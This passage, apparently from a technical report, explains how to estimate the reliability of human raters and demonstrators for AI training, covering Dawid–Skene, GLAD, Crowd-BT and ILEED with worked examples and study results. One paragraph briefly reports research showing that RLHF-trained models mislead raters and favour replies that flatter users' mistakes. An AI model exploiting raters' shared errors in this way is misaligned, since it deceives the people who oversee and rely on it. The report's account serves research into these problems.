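In *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles*, Adams, McGlynn and colleagues (2010) made a similar comparison with real scores for 8,689 physicians. The statistical test confirmed only 968 of the 2,184 physicians in the cheapest quarter as cheaper than average. Among 59 vascular surgeons, it confirmed only one. The researchers still favour testing, but they suggest relaxing the standard of evidence when it is important not to miss people. Relaxing it raised the share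 of physicians the test placed above or below average from 25% to 42%.

The objection applies to few newcomers. Under the assumptions used here, about 100 of every 1,000 new raters would get at least 19 of their first 20 items right, but hardly any of those 100 would truly be right 95% of the time. A developer who trusted the raw scores would overestimate nearly all of them. This reply is weaker if the pool contains a few people far better than everyone else, because a model that assumes a bell curve will shrink their scores too much.

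A low estimate based on 20 items is also a poor reason to reject someone. The newcomer's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 92%, so it makes sense to give them more checked items. If they kept scoring 95%, their estimate would rise to 91.4% after 200 items, well above the veteran's.

Developers can also shrink a score towards the average of a more relevant group. If pharmacists average 88% on questions about drug doses, a new pharmacist's score should move towards 88% rather than the 80% average for all raters. But the group average can't replace the individual's record. *Cost Profiles* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010) found that scores for groups of physicians in Massachusetts were more reliable than scores for individuals but predicted their members' individual scores poorly. A data vendor's excellent average is similarly weak evidence about any one of its raters.

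## Estimating rater reliability when there is no answer key

Every score so far has depended on items with known answers, but most of the work that raters do has no answer key. If several people have judged the same items, an annotator-reliability model can use the pattern of agreement between them to estimate both the right answers and each rater's accuracy.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose three raters decide whether a chatbot's reply about paracetamol is safe or dangerous. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says it is dangerous. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say it is safe, so a majority vote would label it safe.

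If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the developer can compare how probable these votes are under each answer:

- If B is right, the probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If A is right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

B is therefore four times as likely as A, so its probability is 0.8. The better rater's vote multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9/0.1) and each weaker rater's vote multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so six weaker raters would be needed to outvote the better one.

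The calculation needs the raters' accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate these without knowing the right answers, for medical records in which observers make mistakes.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The model has three sets of unknowns: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and a confusion matrix for each rater. The matrix gives the chance of each answer the rater might give, for each category an item might truly belong to. A cautious rater might have this one:

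| | Says "safe" | Says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 70% | 30% |
| Reply is dangerous | 5% | 95% |

When this rater says "dangerous", the odds of danger rise only about threefold (95/30), because the rater also says it about 30% of safe cases. The rater's "safe" label is stronger evidence, raising the odds of safety 14-fold (70/5). A single accuracy score would not separate the rater's caution from their skill, a distinction that mattered a lot among the radiologists.

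The estimation method is called expectation–maximisation, or EM:

1. Start with the votes. If two of three raters say A, give A a probability of two-thirds.
2. Use those probabilities as a provisional answer key and calculate each rater's confusion matrix. An item that is two-thirds likely to be A counts as two-thirds of an A item and one-third of a B item.
3. Average the probabilities over all items to estimate how common each category is.
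4. Recalculate each item's probabilities from the matrices, as in the three-rater example.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let $\pi_t$ be the share of items in category $t$, and let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the chance that rater $j$ says $k$ when the truth is $t$. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, step 4 gives the item a probability $\gamma_{it}$ of belonging to $t$:

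$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_{s} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,y_{ij}}}$$

Step 2 then updates the matrices:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\text{sum of } \gamma_{it} \text{ over items where rater } j \text{ said } k}{\text{sum of } \gamma_{it} \text{ over all items rater } j \text{ judged}}$$

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Suppose the three raters judge a very large number of replies together, half of them safe. The first round estimates their accuracies at 72%, 70% and 70%, because each rater's own vote helped make the provisional key. After five rounds the estimates are about 73%, 65% and 65%. They eventually settle at the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%, and the single vote for B then outweighs the two for A.

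It works because accurate people agree with each other more than inaccurate people do. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of replies, and they agree with each other on 52%. If raters $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, and err independently and equally often on both categories, then

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations, one for each pair, for three unknown accuracies. Two raters give only one equation, so the developer can't tell which of them is better.

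Chance can shift these estimates considerably. With 1,000 shared replies, luck could easily move the 52% agreement rate to 53.5%, which would lower the best rater's estimated accuracy from 90% to 80%. Adding raters helps a lot, since ten people give 45 pairwise agreement rates. Raters who have labelled few items are still hard to score, as they were with an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted the model to 227 raters and found that those with very low scores had mostly labelled very few items.

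Shrinkage helps here too. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide from the makers of the statistical program Stan, suggests priors that favour better-than-chance raters. With two categories, this is equivalent to starting every rater with five right answers and one wrong one in each category. The guide also suggests a hierarchical model.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene labels with majority-vote labels, using simulated votes on which category a shop's products belong to. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on F1, a 100-point measure of accuracy, when trained on the Dawid–Skene labels. For a simpler classifier, the differences stayed below one point. Giving each rater a single weight instead of a full confusion matrix made no difference with three votes per item.

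### Adding the difficulty of each item

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item in a category, regardless of difficulty. Like a raw score, it can therefore unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous comparisons, although Huang and colleagues write that it won't. If the votes on a two-way question lead the model to give each answer a 50% probability, the question counts as half right and half wrong for everyone who answered it. Many such questions pull a rater's score towards 50%.

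GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each item its own difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the chance that rater $i$ labels item $j$ correctly at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's skill and $\beta_j$ is how easy the item is. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and a rater with a skill of 0.5 is right 62% of the time. On a hard item with an easiness of 0.25, they are right 62% and 53% of the time. The fitting procedure alternates between labels and skills as before, and also adjusts each item's easiness. A missed hard item then costs a rater little, much as an O/E ratio excuses a surgeon for losing a very sick patient.

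Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 people labelling 1,000 images. Everyone labelled the easy half correctly. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of all the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The error rates on the hard half were twice as high, because all the errors fell there. The paper reports 25 good labellers for every bad one, but majority voting would then have made almost no mistakes, so bad labellers probably outnumbered good ones.

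Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were only social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile social would have matched the experts on 64%.

GLAD is an item response model, a type of model that examiners use to score tests, but it works without an answer key. The simplest such model, the Rasch model, replaces $\alpha_i\beta_j$ with the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer can fall almost to zero on a very hard item, whereas in GLAD anyone with positive skill has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item. GLAD therefore has no good way to represent a polished false answer that fools most competent raters.

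### Linking raters through shared items

None of these models can compare people whose work never overlaps. If each item has only one rater, there is no agreement to analyse. If two groups of raters share no items, the models can analyse agreement within each group but can't compare one group with the other.

Dawid–Skene can rank less skilled raters higher when hard items go only to some people. In the first example, rater A was right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and rater B on 100% and 70%. Suppose three people with A's skill judge only easy items and three with B's skill judge only hard ones. Any two people in the first group will agree about 90% of the time, and any two in the second 58% of the time. Dawid–Skene would estimate the groups' accuracies at 95% and 70%, even though the second group is more skilled.

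GLAD also can't compare the skill of groups of raters who labeled no items in common. Doubling the skill of everyone in one group and halving the easiness of all their items leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so both versions fit the votes equally well. GLAD will still rank all the raters, because its starting assumptions about skill determine how the groups compare. A developer who doesn't check whether the groups share items may mistake those assumptions for findings.

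Raters can be compared if each judges some items that others also judge. OpenAI did this with 10–20% of each person's comparisons in its summarisation project. Two raters who share no items can still be compared through a chain of colleagues who do, but if only one person connects two groups, any peculiarity in that person's judgment would distort the comparison between them. Drawing the shared items at random from all the work, hard and easy, also keeps them from favouring one group.

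### Preferences between two responses

A rater who compares two responses doesn't assign a category, so a developer needs a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for unreliable people. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced one called Crowd-BT. It gives each rater $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$, the chance of reporting the true preference:

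$$P(k \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \eta_k\,\sigma(r-r') + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r'-r)$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the two responses' rewards and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If a perfectly reliable rater would pick the better response 80% of the time, a rater with a reliability of 0.9 would pick it 74% of the time. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks at random, so the choice has no effect on the rewards. Below 0.5, the choice counts as evidence for the other response.

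Other models multiply the reward gap by the rater's reliability $\beta_k$ instead, which gives $\sigma(\beta_k(r-r'))$. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares the two approaches. They differ most when one response is clearly better. With a gap of 10, a Crowd-BT rater with $\eta = 0.9$ still picks the worse response 10% of the time, while a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ in the scaled model does so less than 1% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click without reading, and the scaled model suits those who read carefully but notice only large differences.

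Both approaches share an ambiguity. Reversing every reward and every rater's reliability leaves the votes exactly as probable as before, so a crowd that is mostly right looks the same as one that is mostly wrong. The developer has to assume that most raters beat chance, or check. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters making 4,000 comparisons and measured how often each method put two objects in the right order:

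| Raters' average accuracy | Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | Crowd-BT, assuming good raters at the start | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When most of the raters were bad, Crowd-BT got the order almost exactly backwards, and five comparisons with known answers were enough to reverse the ranking. Developers should therefore use an answer key if they can get one, even a tiny one.

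The gains were smaller on real data. In the same study, 624 people made 12,728 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% when all raters counted equally. It also estimated that about half of the raters were perfect, but raters averaged only about 20 judgments each, so much of that apparent perfection was probably luck.

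Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested a scaled model on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. Accuracy rose from 79.01% to 79.21%. Gold questions had already removed the worst workers from this dataset, which probably left little to gain. When the researchers added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workers, methods that estimated reliability held up much better than those that treated everyone alike.

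Their mathematical guarantee assumes that items are assigned to workers at random. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates reliability from raters' characteristics, such as age or education, which could help when each person has judged very few items. It treats those characteristics as independent of the prompts and responses, which is doubtful when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's and Meta's did.

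### Whether reliability estimates improve AI models

In the most detailed published trial on RLHF data, Huang and colleagues used Dawid–Skene to estimate which response was better, or whether the two were tied, in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. They dropped the ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. They did the same with 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset. Then they trained two small open models with three methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

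The tests measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Using reliability estimates improved 32 of 36 results and worsened 4, with a median gain of 1.6 percentage points. The largest gains, of 7 to 20 points, all came with SimPO, a training method that had performed badly on HelpSteer2 without the estimates. One model's win rate fell from 32% before training to 12% after training without the estimates, and to 26% after training with them.

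The results for one model on MultiPref help to show where the gains came from:

| Training data | Win rate, adjusted for length (AlpacaEval 2) | Win rate on hard requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary vote, without the pairs raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Dawid–Skene labels | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, with more weight on agreed pairs | 38.3% | 46.6% |

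On hard requests, Dawid–Skene labels did barely better than asking raters how sure they were and dropping the pairs they were unsure about. Dawid–Skene also classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, against 12% for the ordinary vote, so some of its benefit may come from discarding close calls.

The HelpSteer2 results are less informative about individual raters, because the dataset doesn't identify them. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. If different people filled the same position, the model can't have learned how reliable each of them was. *RE-PO* (2025) used the real rater identities in MultiPref to estimate each person's reliability, and it also reports better-performing models.

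There is less evidence that reward models improve. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref and gained 3 points on RewardBench 2, a standard test. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But it used raters' agreement on each pair as a sign of how strong the preference was, and didn't score the raters.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found no benefit from weighting comparisons by outside signs of reliability, such as English proficiency or the number of reviews. The weighting had practically no effect on prediction error on four preference datasets and did harm on two more. Such signs may be poor substitutes for a rater's pattern of agreement, so this result is stronger evidence against using them as weights than against Dawid–Skene.

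Two-way choices are also a hard case for these models. *REALM* (2026) estimated annotators' expertise while training a language model on their labels, and compared the estimates with the true values. It always ranked the annotators correctly. On tasks with more than two options, it estimated the best annotator's expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true value of 0.9, but on a two-option task it estimated 0.28. Most preference comparisons have two options, so a developer may be able to rank annotators but not tell how good each one is.

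### Raters who make the same mistakes

All of these models treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, which is reasonable only if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose four generalists and a pharmacist judge 100 replies about drug doses. Everyone judges 80 of them correctly. The other 20 each contain a confidently stated error that all four generalists accept and the pharmacist rejects. Dawid–Skene would score the generalists at 100% and the pharmacist at 80%, when the generalists were actually right 80% of the time and the pharmacist 100%. Adding more generalists who accept the same errors would make the wrong answers look more certain.

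Raters seem to share some weaknesses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in text written assertively. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people working under time limits approved a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF. More recently, Shapira and colleagues found that many reward models favour replies that endorse a user's mistake, which fits the same pattern. A model trained to please raters will tend to exploit the errors they share, and a reliability model will count those errors as correct.

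Shared errors also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with a standard formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of $n$ and judgments within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{effective number of raters} = \frac{\text{actual number}}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

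Gold questions can expose shared errors. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time and err independently should agree on 68% of questions with two possible answers (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 90%, they are probably making the same mistakes. The gold questions must include the kind of polished falsehood that fools people, and someone must have checked the answers properly. Having raters with different training judge the same items also helps, since a second pharmacist would have made the first look much less like an outlier.

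### Minority views scored as errors

Like filters that remove raters for disagreeing too often, these models treat a consistent minority view as a mistake. Crowd-BT could even reverse the minority's votes. If 70 of 100 raters always accept swearing in a chatbot's replies and 30 always object, it would estimate the objectors' reliability as close to zero and so count their votes in favour of swearing.

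Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer, but their reliability scores still measure how close each rater comes to that estimate. Such models are safer to use when the ratings are evidence about a fact. Coyne gives the example of DeepMind, which asked raters whether replies had broken specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Even then, a developer should check which raters scored low. If they come mostly from one country or profession, they may be reading the question differently.

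### Raters whose accuracy changes

Giving each rater a single reliability score also means assuming that they are equally good at everything and at all times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this assumption as a limitation of the usual models. A programmer may be excellent on code and poor on medicine. An AI developer can handle this by estimating reliability separately for each subject, but each estimate is then based on fewer ratings.

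Changes in a rater's accuracy over time are harder to detect. Suppose a rater judges equal numbers of items in the morning and afternoon, and is right 95% of the time in the morning and 65% in the afternoon. The average is 80%, so the model multiplies the odds by 4 for every vote. It should multiply them by 19 for a morning vote and by less than 2 for an afternoon vote.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress could change raters' preferences as well as their accuracy. People who spend weeks on distressing material might come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over replies that suggest practical help. If 20% of judgments come from people under such strain, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Extra raters won't remove this shift, because it pushes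 in one direction. A reward model fitted to the new split would score the comforting reply about 0.12 higher, and training against that model could widen the gap.

The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, with no data from raters. Its evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and by its own account little is known about people who rank chatbot replies. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one public model and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. This would test whether the measurements work, but it couldn't show that raters' stress caused any difference, because the versions also differ in their training data and methods.

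The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content. Only developers and their vendors have the records needed to test this. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* included fatigue among its signals for about 98,000 comparisons from Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbots. Weighting by those signals made practically no difference, but Arena's visitors don't work long shifts on violent prompts, so the result doesn't test the prediction.

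A developer can easily check for both kinds of change. Repeating a few items at the start and end of a shift would reveal a rater who tires. To detect a shared shift in preferences, the developer could give the same neutral and emotional prompts to teams that handle distressing material and teams that don't, ideally after assigning people to those teams at random.

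## Copying the best demonstrators or learning from all of them

Once a developer has estimated how good its demonstrators are, it can copy only the best ones, but this discards most of the examples. Models trained on everyone's work have often done as well or better.

### Tests with doctors

In the most direct test, from 2018, researchers at a university hospital built software that suggests orders, such as blood tests and scans, for newly admitted patients. It learned from the orders clinicians had placed for similar patients between 2010 and 2013. The researchers compared how many of each clinician's patients died within 30 days with the number expected. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually few patient deaths and 110 had unusually many. The researchers trained one version of the software on 1,046 patients of the low-mortality clinicians, another on 1,046 patients of the high-mortality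 clinicians, and a third on 5,230 patients of clinicians regardless of their mortality record.

The researchers checked the suggestions against clinical guidelines for six common diagnoses. They measured the match by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen recommended order above a randomly chosen order that isn't recommended. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a guideline recommends three of five possible orders, and the software ranks those three first, second and fourth. The software ranks the recommended order higher in five of the six possible pairs of a recommended order and one that isn't, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

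| Source of the order list | Match with guidelines (AUROC) | Match with care of patients who did better than expected (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Lists that hospital staff wrote by hand | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Copying the clinicians with the best results therefore did worse than copying everyone, but the winning version also had five times as many patients to learn from, which could explain the gap. The researchers describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, which allows for the effect of quantity, but we can't tell from these scores how large that effect was. Training another version on 1,046 patients drawn at random from all clinicians would give a clean comparison. Quantity would explain the gap if this version's scores fell to the level of the low-mortality version, while scores that stayed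 near 0.9 would mean the low-mortality clinicians were worse to copy.

The low-mortality clinicians may also not have been much better than the rest. Several clinicians usually treat each hospital patient, so one clinician's death count partly reflects luck and colleagues' work. Guidelines reflect what the profession broadly agrees on, so scoring against them favours a model of typical practice and penalises software for copying a doctor who rightly departs from them.

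A companion study, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018), compared orders from teams that included trainee doctors with orders from services staffed only by senior doctors. Practice varied somewhat, but the software's top suggestions were similar. For the most common decisions, it may not matter much which doctors the software copies.

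Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, chose their experts by reputation. They asked 437 clinicians at Penn Medicine, a US health system, to name colleagues who were especially good at diagnosing patients with unclear problems. They then picked 25 experts from the network of nominations made by the 93 who replied. They trained a general model on about 509,000 visits to all clinicians by patients aged 65 or over, then trained a copy of it further on visits to the experts.

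The further training made the model worse at predicting which diagnoses clinicians would record. Its average AUROC across diagnoses fell from 0.90 to 0.82. The model was almost perfect on very common conditions, such as high blood pressure, both before and after this training, but its typical score on rare ones fell from 0.83 to 0.66. In the test year, the experts' visits included only 522 of the 649 diagnoses that appeared across all visits, so the experts had probably supplied few examples of many conditions.

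That test favours the general model, because most of the diagnoses in it came from clinicians who weren't among the 25. In a fairer, blinded review, ten clinicians examined 799 visits, each paired with either one model's suggestions or the real clinician's decisions, and marked what was wrong or missing. They found no significant difference between the two models.

The experts' patients also seem to have been different. Clinicians recorded abnormal cholesterol or other blood fats at 36% of all visits in the test year but at 22% of visits to the experts. Streiffer and colleagues accept that their results can't separate expertise from differences in patients, referrals or record-keeping.

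### When more examples are worth more than better ones

A model that copies only the best people has a better target but fewer examples from which to learn it. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain disease should get a particular test. Clinicians in general order it for 84% of them, and the best clinicians for 88%. If a model estimates the right rate from $n$ patients whose clinicians order the test at rate $p$, its expected squared error is

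$$(0.90 - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The first term is bias, which no amount of data removes. The second is variance, the effect of chance, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If the best clinicians see a fifth of the patients, the typical errors (the square roots of these values) are:

| Patients with the disease | Copying everyone | Copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, of whom the best clinicians see 1,000 | 6.0 points | 2.2 points |
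| 50, of whom the best clinicians see 10 | 7.9 points | 10.5 points |

Selecting the best clinicians works much better than learning from all of them for the common disease, but worse for the rare one. The two methods do equally well when the best clinicians have seen about 25 patients with the disease. If luck inflated their scores and they really order the test for only 85% of patients, that number rises to about 90. Selection is therefore less worthwhile when scores are unreliable, even if the people selected are slightly better than average.

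This trade-off is weaker for real models because they apply what they learn about one disease to similar ones. A language model that has already learned a lot may also need few demonstrations, as Meta found with *Llama 2*. In such cases a developer can probably be choosier about demonstrators.

Robotics offers a cleaner comparison of quality and quantity than the hospital did. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, report results for a robot arm that has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Six people steered the arm to produce 300 demonstrations, 100 from each of three pairs of operators ranked by skill. These are the success rates of a standard imitation method that treats all demonstrations alike:

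| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pair | 100 | 39.3% |
| Middle pair | 100 | 45.3% |
| Best pair | 100 | 66.0% |
| Worst and middle pairs | 200 | 55.3% |
| Worst and best pairs | 200 | 73.3% |
| Middle and best pairs | 200 | 74.0% |
| Everyone | 300 | 78.0% |

Quality mattered, since training on the best pair's 100 demonstrations worked better than training on 200 from the other four operators. But adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the best pair's still raised the success rate from 66% to 73%, and training on all 300 worked best. A developer with a budget for only 100 demonstrations should therefore have hired the best pair, but had no reason to discard any of the 300 if they were already collected. The small differences in the table mean little, because there were only six operators and the margins of error were as large as six points.

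### How a crowd can beat its members

If people make different mistakes, the group's most common answer can be better than any member's, so adding weaker people's work can do more than reduce the effect of chance. The Hospitalist's *Unpacking misdiagnosis* describes research that combined the top three diagnoses of several clinicians. Groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for individuals and 66.3% for specialists working alone on cases in their own field.

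Training a model to imitate many people can have an effect similar to a vote, without anyone organising one. Suppose many chess players face the same position, and each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A model trained on their games learns these percentages, and a setting called temperature controls how it uses them to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the players did, so it also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the most common move, which in this case is the best one.

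In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that when everyone faces the same situations equally often, a perfect imitator running at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best person it copies, because its average result is the average of theirs. They then tested low temperatures on chess, using public records of about a billion online games. They trained three models, each only on players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 (stronger players have higher ratings), and gave them the text of the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against a chess program set to three levels of strength.

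At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, so having stronger teachers made little difference. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues think this third model failed because stronger players choose more similar moves, leaving fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove. Moves did become less varied as the ceiling rose, but they could measure this only in positions that many games share, which excludes most of the middle of a game. Three models are also too few to establish the cause. The experiment shows that a crowd can beat its best member, but not whether it can beat a select group of the same players, because no model learned from strong players alone.

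Lowering the temperature helped most in a few critical positions. For the model with a ceiling of 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. That fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until one blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

The same vote makes shared mistakes worse. If 60% of the players fall for a trap and 40% find the best move, a model at low temperature will play into the trap every time, and so play that position worse than the people it copied. Streiffer and colleagues raise this problem in medicine. If clinicians have long overlooked depression or dementia in some groups of patients, a model that copies all of them will learn to overlook it too.

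Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined when learning from many experts still helps in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The 20 or so experts who knew a given fact agreed, while the others gave scattered wrong answers.

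Where non-experts share misconceptions, the model can still be more accurate than everyone it copies if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose half the questions a model gets are about tax and half are about employment law. A tax adviser is right on 90% of tax questions and 50% of law questions, and a lawyer is the reverse, so each scores 70% overall. If each writes 80% of their examples in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 82% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$). If each splits their examples equally between the two fields, the model is right 70% of the time, the same as each of them.

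Abreu and colleagues put the condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$, as

$$E\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a$ is how well expert $a$ does on a question, $g_a$ is the share of that question's examples that come from $a$, and $E$ is the average over all questions. On the whole, experts who are better at a question must supply more of its examples. In their simulations, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they rarely answered questions outside their fields.

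Assigning tasks at random lets a developer compare demonstrators fairly, but it also makes tax advisers write about employment law. The developer can get most of the benefits of both random assignment and expertise by assigning a small test batch at random and letting people write most of the training examples in their own fields.

A model can sometimes also combine facts that no single person knows. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where the founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on many such facts and asked it questions that required combining two facts from different experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple patterns. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Preliminary experiments suggested that model size made little difference to this skill.

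### Weighting people by skill

A developer can keep all the examples but learn more from some demonstrators than others. Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, simultaneously estimates each demonstrator's skill and the best way to act, without an answer key. This is roughly what Dawid–Skene does for raters, but it is harder with demonstrators because they rarely face identical situations, so the method has to compare their behaviour in similar ones.

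ILEED describes each situation $s$ by a list of numbers, $f(s)$, for the skills it demands, and each person $i$ by a matching list, $\omega_i$, for how good they are at each skill. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives a total, which the method converts into an expertise level between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_i(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(s)\cdot\omega_i}}$$

It then assumes that the person follows the best policy, $\pi$, to the extent of their expertise and otherwise picks at random from the $|A|$ available actions:

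$$P(i \text{ does } a \text{ in } s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Suppose a robot can move in four directions and only one is correct. A person with an expertise of 0.9 moves in the correct direction 92.5% of the time and in each wrong direction 2.5% of the time, so seeing them go left multiplies the odds that left is correct by 37. A person with an expertise of 0.2 moves in the correct direction 40% of the time and in each wrong direction 20% of the time, so seeing them go left only doubles the odds. Training adjusts the policy and the numbers that describe each situation and each person together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise level is 1, the method becomes ordinary imitation.

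Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7% and a maximum of 60%. In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, only one of ten demonstrators was competent and the others acted almost at random. Ordinary imitation scored 0.18 out of a possible 1, and ILEED scored 0.91. But ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten demonstrators were almost perfect, so some of its advantage in that grid must have come from something other than spotting the competent person.

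On the robot arm, the gains from weighting were smaller and appeared only when data were short. ILEED raised the success rate from 66.0% to 72.7% on the best pair's demonstrations and from 39.3% to 46.7% on the worst pair's. On all 300 demonstrations, ILEED and the unweighted method both scored 78.0%.

ILEED also estimated players' skill from chess endgames without seeing their ratings. It ranked five groups of players correctly, but its estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, and the top two groups were nearly tied.

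In most of these experiments, one skill level per person worked as well as a separate level for each situation. Separate levels helped when three simulated demonstrators were each expert in a different task. When they acted almost at random outside their own task, the best demonstrator averaged 0.44 across the three tasks, while ILEED averaged 0.70. When all three were expert at every task, the demonstrators scored 0.94 and ILEED scored 0.89, so weighting slightly lowered performance when there was no weakness to correct.

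ILEED's main assumption is that bad demonstrators are noisy versions of good ones. This fits a robot operator with shaky hands well, but not a tax adviser who always uses last year's threshold, because that mistake is consistent. If most advisers make it, ILEED will learn the wrong threshold and score an adviser who uses the right one as unskilled.

ILEED can also treat deliberate variety as error. Suppose good doctors give one of two treatments to 80% of patients and the other to 20%, for reasons missing from the records. Doctors who always favoured the first treatment but had an expertise of only 0.6 would produce the same split ($0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$), so ILEED might infer that the first treatment is always right. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can rule out such mistakes under certain conditions, one of which is that it starts with the correct description of each situation,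 though in practice it has to learn that too.

### Judging decisions instead of people

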